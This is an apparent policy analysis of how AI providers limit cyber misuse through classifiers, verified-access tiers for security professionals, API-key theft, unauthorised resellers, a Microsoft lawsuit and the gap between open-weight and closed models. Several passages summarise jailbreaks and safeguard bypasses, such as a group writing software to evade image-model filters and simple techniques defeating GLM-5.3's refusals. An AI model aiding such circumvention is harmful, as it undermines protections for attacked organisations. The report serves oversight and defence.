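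Nobody has directly compared the burden of blocking on attackers with the burden on defenders. Campbell and colleagues tested only defenders, so their study can't show that attackers are burdened less. The OALABS logs recorded ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 of an attacker's sessions, a far lower rate than the 12.2 percent of students' requests refused in the competition study. Comparing these rates is unreliable because the attacker used newer models inside coding agents and the competition study counted unhelpful answers as refusals.

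A fair comparison would also consider how much each side loses by switching to its next-best model. A block that takes an hour from each of a thousand testers is worthwhile if it stops one attacker from breaking into a power company, but not if the attacker can get the same help from a free model. The argument is a good reason to keep blocks narrow, but not to abandon them.

Anthropic accepts much of this in its reply. It agrees that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and responsibly disclose software flaws, so it never meant to block all such work. It intends to block only abilities that other models lack. That also answers the point about switching, because an attacker who left Fable 5 would then get less elsewhere. The company hasn't always kept to that principle, as its response to the Amazon report shows.

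Anthropic also compares strict safeguards with not releasing the model at all. Before Fable 5, only selected organisations could use a model of its class. A security worker whose requests the classifiers sent to Opus 4.8 lost no access they had before, and could use Fable 5 for other work. This is a good defence of a cautious launch, but it weakens as competitors release equally strong models, because customers then compare the safeguards with what they could get elsewhere.

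The providers have some evidence that their safeguards work. Fable 5's classifiers prevented any progress on the hacking tasks in an internal test where attackers did not try to get around the classifiers. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known methods of getting past safeguards. Paid outside testers found no universal method in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

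Results from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in its cases up to August, perhaps because the safeguards kept attackers away. But Fable 5 had been open to ordinary customers for only about two months by then, and several attackers had already done great damage with Opus and Sonnet, so they may not have needed anything stronger.

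## Verified access for security professionals, 2026

When a provider can't tell what a request is for, it can check the person who sent it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to offer verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. This brought back some of the vetting OpenAI had once done for GPT-3 apps, but the companies now vet people and their employers instead of programs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) showed the need for this access in August, when it reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

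### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), individuals could avoid some of the new automatic checks by verifying their identity, and teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only group. Even verified users were not allowed to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

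In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave some vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

In August the programme became Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the automatic checks that run outside the model. Daybreak Red adds separate models that OpenAI has trained for security work, which matters because a model can still refuse requests after those checks are removed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits.

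| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose requests beyond Blue's intended use, so the 2.0 percent figure doesn't measure how useful Blue is for studying malware or checking patches. But a penetration tester with only Blue gains almost nothing for the most offensive part of the job.

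Under OpenAI's rules of late November, Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models. An organisation needs Red to get looser safeguards on those. The newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 with stricter checks. The program had one level, which lifted only the block on dual-use work. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to the stronger Claude Mythos.

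In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes applying to the program in September. Van de Meer, a German blogger who does occasional security research, had kept running into the safeguards, once while tracking down an operating system bug. The application required a photo ID, a description of the work and public evidence of it. A blog and some online profiles served as the evidence.

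On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single access level with three tiers, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. Every tier includes Mythos, so an individual bug hunter who passes verification can use a class of model that only hand-picked organisations had in the spring.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
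| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Malware analysis, response to break-ins, sorting reported flaws, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Blue, including confirming that a flaw is real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
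| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |

Anthropic is much more specific than OpenAI about the evidence it wants. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a physical identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number.

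Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, membership of a professional body, or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with none of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show a redacted example of recent work. A company's own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access, and the applicant must show what it can't do with Red Team Access.

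OpenAI asks about an applicant's organisation, its security abilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI's decision also depends on the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that, which makes it hard to reconcile with the clear, objective criteria OpenAI promised in April.

### What verified users still can't do

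Anthropic prohibits users in every tier from destroying data or devices on a large scale, knocking services offline, causing physical damage, extorting anyone or interfering in elections. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, but users can avoid this rule by not stating their intent. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers breaking into any system without authorisation, including with methods that security testers use every day.

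The higher tiers allow some techniques that lower tiers block, but restrict what they can be used for. Ordinary members of the programme were still blocked in May from techniques such as hiding inside a network, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Red teams need such techniques, so a provider that wants to serve them has to allow the techniques and forbid only unauthorised use. The provider then depends on monitoring to detect violations.

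This is why Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, unless they already have an exemption for its strongest models. By default, its staff must also be able to review what the automatic systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't support such reviews yet, so only customers with an exemption can join through it. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero retention, which requires a separate arrangement. Customers with zero retention must set up an additional safety system before using GPT-6 Cyber.

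Both companies have also tightened the rules on logins and API keys, since a thief with a verified customer's key would get that customer's looser safeguards. OpenAI told individual Daybreak users to start using hardware security keys by 1 September, and it accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use API keys that expire within seven days until 15 December 2026, after which it will allow no API keys. Red Team and Specialized customers already have to turn theirs off.

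For agent wrappers that don't use an API key, Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the program proves its identity through the customer's own login system and receives a short-lived credential. This is routine work for a large company, but a small team that runs its agents from a script with a key pasted into it will have to rebuild part of its setup.

For most approved organisations, restrictions loosen only after an administrator turns on the access for particular people or projects. OpenAI's customers generally have to select it for the request as well. The company therefore chooses which of its employees get the access. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to attest that they carry out background checks, so it leaves much of the vetting of individual testers to their employer.

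### Firms that build products on an API

When a company sells a product built on a model, the model's provider hasn't checked that company's customers. If verified access extended to them, one approved firm could give thousands of unchecked people a model with looser safeguards. OpenAI therefore bars customers from reselling Daybreak access, embedding it in a product or using it to serve outside users. It had the same rule under Trusted Access.

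OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an exception for approved partners. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and other security companies may use the models in their products and services, while access to the model itself stays with the partner. Under the *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, a product has to confine the model to limited tasks and selected outputs. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer gets the result. Most of the named partners are large, but they also include specialist firms such as SpecterOps and NCC Group.

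Anthropic reviews each product or service separately and sorts it by how much control the customer has. A ten-person firm might want to sell automated penetration tests.

| What the firm sells | Anthropic's category | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff run the agent and send the client a report they have reviewed | Managed service | Open to applications |
| The client presses a button and gets a list of confirmed flaws, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Constrained product | Open, for Defense Access only and with data retention |
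| The client types instructions to the agent | Unconstrained product | Not yet available |

The second product could help find and confirm flaws but couldn't carry out a full break-in, which requires Red Team Access. The third most resembles an ordinary agent wrapper, and the firm can't offer it with loosened safeguards at all. The firm could still build it on the standard models, but Anthropic says their safeguards "block most cyber work".

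These rules are hard on small firms, which may not have the staff to run a managed service. But they reflect what Anthropic can see, because an unconstrained product would send it a stranger's instructions under the account of a company it trusts. In October Anthropic was refusing to review any products, and by December it had opened applications for constrained ones, so it may extend the rules further as it gains experience.

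A firm can also keep its own security work apart from its customers, because both companies let an organisation confine verified access to a separate API project or workspace. On Anthropic's Team plans, verified access covers every user, so a firm on such a plan can't serve customers from the same organisation without approval.

Most companies that build on an API do no security work and face lighter duties. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to show a government ID to use some of its models through the API. It also advises companies to make their users log in and to attach a safety identifier for each one. These identifiers can't carry verified status, because they show only that two requests came from the same account, not who the person is or what work they are qualified to do.

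### People who qualify and don't get in

Individuals get less than organisations from both programmes. In August OpenAI described Daybreak as open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue. Anthropic is more generous with models, giving individuals access to Mythos, but it also reserves Red Team Access for organisations.

Freelance penetration testers find it hardest to qualify. A one-person business can't show two certified testers, so it needs an accreditation or other proof in its own name. A freelancer who is just starting out probably has none, and might have hoped to use the model to find their first publicly credited flaw. A junior tester at an approved company is better off because the company and more experienced colleagues provide the evidence. Under the tiers, lacking an established employer is therefore a bigger disadvantage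 than being young or inexperienced.

The companies have a fair reason to want a record of published findings, which takes years to build and is much harder to fake than a description of one's work. Anthropic tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 form asked for a LinkedIn profile in 2020.

Cost is now less of an obstacle. Mboizi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for local governments, water systems, community banks and others with few resources. The subsidy may greatly help a small town's security team, but it doesn't help freelancers whom the rules exclude from Red.

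Some organisations face obstacles that better paperwork can't remove. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest tester in a country whose government seizes data may therefore be refused access and have little recourse, even though Anthropic isn't accusing the tester of anything.

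Other applicants fail verification without learning why. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes applying as an individual. Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI, accepted the researcher's documents, but OpenAI's page then displayed an error saying that the identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible, with a suggestion to try again. Four or five attempts gave the same result. The researcher says that a colleague on the same team got in after several tries on different devices, and that Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly.

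This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had an undisclosed reason. The larger problem is that support workers couldn't override or explain the decision, and the programme allowed no retries or appeals, according to a staff reply in the thread. OpenAI repeated this on its help page in August. On the same page, it admitted to a technical error in verification, after which it had removed some individuals' access to Blue and apologised. OpenAI knows its process makes mistakes, so it needs a way for applicants to report them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with better evidence.

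### The cost in privacy

Applicants give up privacy by handing identity documents to the provider or its contractor and, usually, by letting the provider keep what they write.

SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic might require some people whose accounts it had flagged to provide a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic said the policy applied to a small group and gave them a way to appeal. Users had previously objected to how long Persona keeps data and to its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic. Individuals who apply for Defense Access may have to provide much the same material, although this policy was not for security professionals.

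Retaining conversations creates a problem specific to security work, because a tester's conversations with an agent can contain a client's passwords, a map of its network and a list of unfixed flaws. The client may have forbidden the tester to share any of this. A provider that stores thousands of testers' conversations also becomes an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic's planned system for storing data on infrastructure that customers control would reduce this risk for eligible organisations.

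Van de Meer accepts identity verification as a condition of access, and would have been more worried if it were not required. That is reasonable for someone who already publishes under their own name. But researchers who investigate criminal gangs or hostile governments may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and neither programme has a tier for anonymous users.

### Identity and intent

Checking a passport confirms an applicant's identity but doesn't reveal their intentions. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bug bounties, and so would look on paper like the individual bug hunters whom Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access. The alleged front company linked to CyberCartel shows that criminals can also pose as a security business, although Red Team Access would have required more than a registration number.

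Helton, who works in red teaming, got dual-use access to Claude within a few days of applying in April and thought the check "wasn't exactly robust". Claude Code then complied with a type of request that the approval email had said would stay forbidden. This was one test of a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, but it suggests that the limits on dual-use access can fail even when the company has correctly identified the customer.

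An identity check can be useful even if it doesn't prove intent. Suppose 100,000 honest testers and ten attackers apply, and the check passes 90 percent of the testers and 10 percent of the attackers. The provider then verifies 90,000 testers and one attacker, and turns away 10,000 honest testers. This is far safer than loosening the safeguards for everybody. Compared with blocking everybody, it lets 90,000 testers do their work but leaves one attacker with fewer obstacles. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much damage the attacker can do before a monitor notices.

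The check also makes attackers easier to trace. The beginner in the OALABS logs gave Claude a CV with his full name, so he might well have been careless enough to verify under his own name too. A more careful criminal would have to use someone else's documents or account, or go without the looser safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledged in May that widening access safely requires confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the owner of those systems has agreed. The programmes are best at verifying identity. To check targets and consent, they rely mostly on customers' own statements and on what monitors can infer from the traffic.

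A provider could ask testers to prove that they control a target, for example by placing a code on the website before an agent attacks it. Anthropic already does something similar with cloud accounts, where applicants run a command to prove that they are administrators. Proof of control would work well for companies that test their own systems and for clients willing to cooperate. It wouldn't suit bug hunters, who often have a company's general permission to test its products but no control over its servers.

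### The comparison with banks

OpenAI describes its checks as a form of KYC, short for "know your customer", the banking term for verifying who clients are and watching for suspicious activity. Helton develops the comparison, noting that American banks must identify each customer, learn the customer's normal activity, and examine high-risk customers more closely. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act, banks can be liable for what criminals do with their accounts, even if they deliberately avoided finding out.

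The identity checks and the extra scrutiny of offensive work match the banks' duties quite closely. Helton also compares a bank's knowledge of normal activity to the classifiers that reject suspicious commands, but these match less closely. A classifier applies the same rule to every customer in a tier, while a bank checks whether a transfer is unusual for the particular customer. A provider could do the same by comparing an agent's targets with the work the customer described when applying. It would then quickly notice if an in-house team that said it would test its own servers began targeting a foreign ministry.

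Banks also know more than model providers about the other party. When money moves between two accounts, each bank has identified its own customer, so investigators can usually find both parties. When an agent attacks a server, the provider has identified only the tester. The server's owner has no part in the arrangement and may not know it exists.

The greatest difference is legal. A bank that neglects its checks can face penalties, and a customer who fails them will meet similar checks at the next bank. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their programmes voluntarily and wrote their own criteria, and an attacker they reject can look for a model whose provider doesn't verify users. Helton wonders whether the companies are partly protecting themselves against future lawsuits, and expects the first such case to decide whether verification helps them. If courts made providers liable for what verified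 customers do, the checks would probably become more thorough, but the companies would also have a strong reason to reject anyone whose honesty was expensive to establish, and freelancers would likely be among the first rejected.

Outsiders can't yet check how well verified access works, as banking regulators can by inspecting a bank's records, because neither company has published how many applicants it approves or rejects, how often verified users still meet refusals in real work, or how many it has caught misusing their access. The "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams that OpenAI cited in April were a target, and its 95 percent completion rate comes from a test. The most useful missing figure is the share of verified accounts that each company has banned for misuse, alongside the share for unverified accounts doing similar work. Even that comparison could mislead, since companies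 may monitor verified users more closely and so catch more of them.

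## Stolen keys, resellers and open-weight models

Sign-up checks, verified access and bans all apply to accounts. They work only if the account holder is sending the requests and the model runs on the provider's servers. An attacker with a stolen API key sends requests through someone else's account, and anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the provider's servers.

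### Attackers with someone else's key

According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, and the key also helps hide the attacker because the provider attributes the activity to the owner.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who attacked organisations connected with European politics, worked for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. The accounts belonged to legitimate customers, so stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have helped.

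The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several of the organisations they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One affiliate also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies before targeting AI companies. In one of the earlier attacks, the criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The attacker then broke into an AI vendor's system for running evaluations and took the vendor's keys to several providers. From then on, the attacker used those keys to attack the vendor and unrelated targets. A second campaign hit about thirty AI companies in roughly four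 days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Misuse may be especially hard to spot when the stolen key belongs to an AI company. A company that evaluates models may run its own hacking tests, so a real attack using its key could look like routine testing. Anthropic says the thieves took all of these keys from its customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems.

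### Unauthorised resellers

Many stolen keys end up with resellers who offer cheap access to models without the provider's permission and replace each key when it stops working. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, also cheated its customers. It advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent their requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

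Some of those customers presumably just wanted a bargain. They paid for a model they didn't get, and any attack someone later ran with their logins would have appeared under their names.

Resellers also make monitoring harder. If a student and an extortionist buy from the same reseller, their requests may arrive under the same key, so the provider sees homework questions and hacking requests as one customer's activity. A legitimate company that builds on the API can label each of its users with a safety identifier, but a reseller of stolen access has no reason to.

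### Banning the victim

Suppose a travel agency runs its booking assistant on one API key, and a thief uses that key to attack a hospital. If the provider bans the agency's account, the assistant stops working and the agency could lose days of business, while the thief could be using another stolen key within minutes. But if the provider leaves the key active while it investigates, the attack continues.

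Disabling only the stolen key and warning the owner does less damage, particularly if the agency gave each of its programs a separate key. A new key won't help for long if the thief can still reach the agency's computers. Anthropic describes malicious software that kept collecting new logins after victims reset the old ones. The owner therefore has to find out how the thief got the key before relying on a new one.

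The provider also has to work out whether it is dealing with a victim or a malicious customer. If a key has been used for hotel bookings for a year and is then used to explore a hospital network, it has probably been stolen. Comparing current use with past use is much less useful for a new customer, or for a security firm that explores networks every day. Since a malicious customer can also falsely claim that a key was stolen, the provider can't restore an account just because its owner reports a theft.

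Classifiers avoid part of this problem because they screen each request, regardless of who owns the key. If one blocks the thief's request for ransomware, the agency can keep taking bookings. Providers therefore need to check requests even if they verify every customer.

Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Spending limits can reduce how much computing a thief gets. Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them, and the companies have begun to require them from some vetted security users. Providers could require them from everyone, but this would burden hobbyists.

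### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has pursued key thieves in court. The company sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, and in late July 2024 it noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate forbidden content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the keys were taken from public websites where they had been left exposed. In December Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia, according to Paganini (2025).

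The case concerns images rather than agents. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the complaint alleges that the group used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make sexual content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Much like other resellers, the group's members allegedly wrote software to bypass the service's safeguards and sold access to other people.

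Microsoft cut off the group's access and strengthened its security, as the news site teiss reports. It also obtained a court order to seize a website that it considered crucial to the operation, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and labelled the network Storm-2139.

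The results Microsoft had announced by then didn't include a judgment against anyone. The company filed the suit about five months after noticing the misuse, which is far too slow to stop an attack in progress. A judgment might also be hard to enforce in Iran. But a lawsuit can reach people whom a ban can't, because someone whose real name appears in a complaint can't become anonymous again by buying another key.

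### Several providers, each with part of the picture

When an attacker uses several companies' models, each provider sees only some of the evidence. In the Mexican government break-ins, OpenAI's model processed server data and Anthropic's ran the commands. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a Chinese influence operator had also used more than one model, and noted that offenders may switch models between stages of an operation. OpenAI publishes its cases partly so that other companies can recognise similar activity.

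Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities and, where appropriate, with other companies. Its report on GTG-1002 lacked indicators of compromise, but its September 2026 report includes them for several hacking groups. Anthropic also receives information from outside. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led it to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

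Both companies mostly describe sharing what they learned from an investigation. This helps others recognise an attacker next time, but is less useful during an attack, when both providers may lack the evidence to open an investigation. In the Mexican case, the names of the same government servers probably appeared in the traffic to both companies. If the companies had compared the targets of suspicious sessions, they might have connected the two halves of the operation.

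Such comparisons would reduce honest users' privacy somewhat. A penetration tester's targets are the tester's clients, whose identities are often confidential. A shared list of banned customers would be worse, since one provider's mistake could cut somebody off from every leading model at once. If the list included the owners of stolen keys, victims of theft could lose access too. Sharing an attacker's internet addresses and malicious files carries less risk for honest customers than sharing names, though an honest customer can have the same address as an attacker.

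### How far open-weight models trail

These account controls don't apply to someone running a downloaded model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers of open-weight models can't monitor every copy, ban users or withdraw a model after release. They can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

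In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. Attacking one of the networks, which had about 20 computers, required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Real attacks are harder, because nobody was defending these networks and clumsy moves carried no penalty.

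Later estimates for hacking are similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither model completed the hardest one.

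The gap in general ability may be smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
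|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counted to the release of Kimi's weights |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |

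These methods differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but the gap is a matter of months in all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, and in November anyone with enough hardware could download a model that performed comparably in these tests.

Safeguards on open-weight models are also weaker in practice. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI also found that two earlier open-weight models refused only occasionally, and that these refusals hardly affected its tests.

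### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to make it less capable beforehand. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, did this with K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at attacking software as training progressed. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Before releasing the weights, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

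Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its in-house test, an agent received a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had up to three attempts to exploit it. The scores are in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
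| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Finding and exploiting a software flaw depends largely on understanding code, so a developer probably can't remove much more of this skill by changing the training data without making the model a worse programmer.

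Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its release from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded by its own test, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. It seems to have been less successful on longer attacks, because AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new networks. Someone with the weights could also train the model on security material again, though that would be expensive for a model of this size.

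Moonshot argues that open access also benefits defenders, for example when checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Fasano and colleagues, despite their criticism of GLM-5.3, agree that such abilities can help defenders. If so, the cuts also hurt honest users. A developer can lift a classifier for a verified user, such as a hospital's security team, but can't do the same with the cuts.

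### Does blocking only move offenders elsewhere?

Some critics of strict safeguards suggest that blocked attackers can always switch easily to a less restricted model. If that were true, blocking at the API would inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

Attackers' behaviour suggests that switching to open-weight models would have had significant drawbacks for many of them. Although free alternatives existed the whole time, they have stolen keys, bought access from criminal resellers and returned after bans, and GTG-50020 attacked about thirty companies in pursuit of an unreleased model. Storm-2139's customers paid for access to a hosted image generator even though people could already make pictures with free models on a home computer.

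Attackers probably chose hosted models over open-weight ones because the hosted models were better, easier to use or already built into convenient coding agents. Cost doesn't fully explain the choice, because a stolen key is free to the thief but some open-weight models are nearly free too. AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Wanting to avoid detection doesn't explain it either, because running a model on the attacker's own computer hides the work from every provider.

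*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, supports the first of these. It found that the best closed models clearly outperformed Kimi K3 in the hardest tests. They seemed to differ less in their knowledge of security than in how reliably they kept a long operation going and recovered from setbacks. That reliability matters most to an attacker who can't take over when the agent gets stuck.

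Hardware is another obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when stored at half a byte each. That is more than forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most people would have to rent computers or use a company that hosts the model, and that company can set its own rules, watch its traffic and close accounts. An attacker who leaves Claude for Kimi may therefore still depend on an API provider that can stop them, though its checks are probably looser. Smaller models need much less hardware but are less capable.

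There is less evidence of offenders using local models. The surveillance platform in Mali ran on a local model, but its builder had used Claude to write the software. CyberCartel added Kimi to its system but kept using Claude and Grok, and it isn't clear whether it hosted Kimi itself. In the Cisco Talos logs, hackers mostly used closed models. These logs are better evidence on which models attackers use than the providers' own cases, because a provider never learns of an attacker who uses only local models.

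All this evidence comes from before the latest open-weight models, or from their first weeks. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, GLM-5.3 drew official assessments in September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. Attackers who preferred Claude in the spring may choose differently now. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. A disclosed flaw doesn't show which model, if any, found it, so the wave doesn't show whether attackers have switched models.

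Blocking can prevent much of the harm even if most blocked attackers switch. Suppose a provider blocks 100 attackers, each of whom would have broken into one company. Forty give up, 40 switch to a weaker model that succeeds half the time, and 20 do just as well elsewhere. That leaves 40 break-ins instead of 100, even though 60 attackers switched. If the weaker model becomes as good as the blocked one, the number rises to 60, because the block then stops only the attackers who gave up. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

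The main gain for a provider is time. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became freely available. They still had to fix those flaws and get the fixes to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. A head start of a few months is therefore most useful to organisations that install updates quickly.

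The head start ends once a free model does the same work as well. After that, a block mainly stops beginners who can't set up the free model, and it also hinders honest testers.
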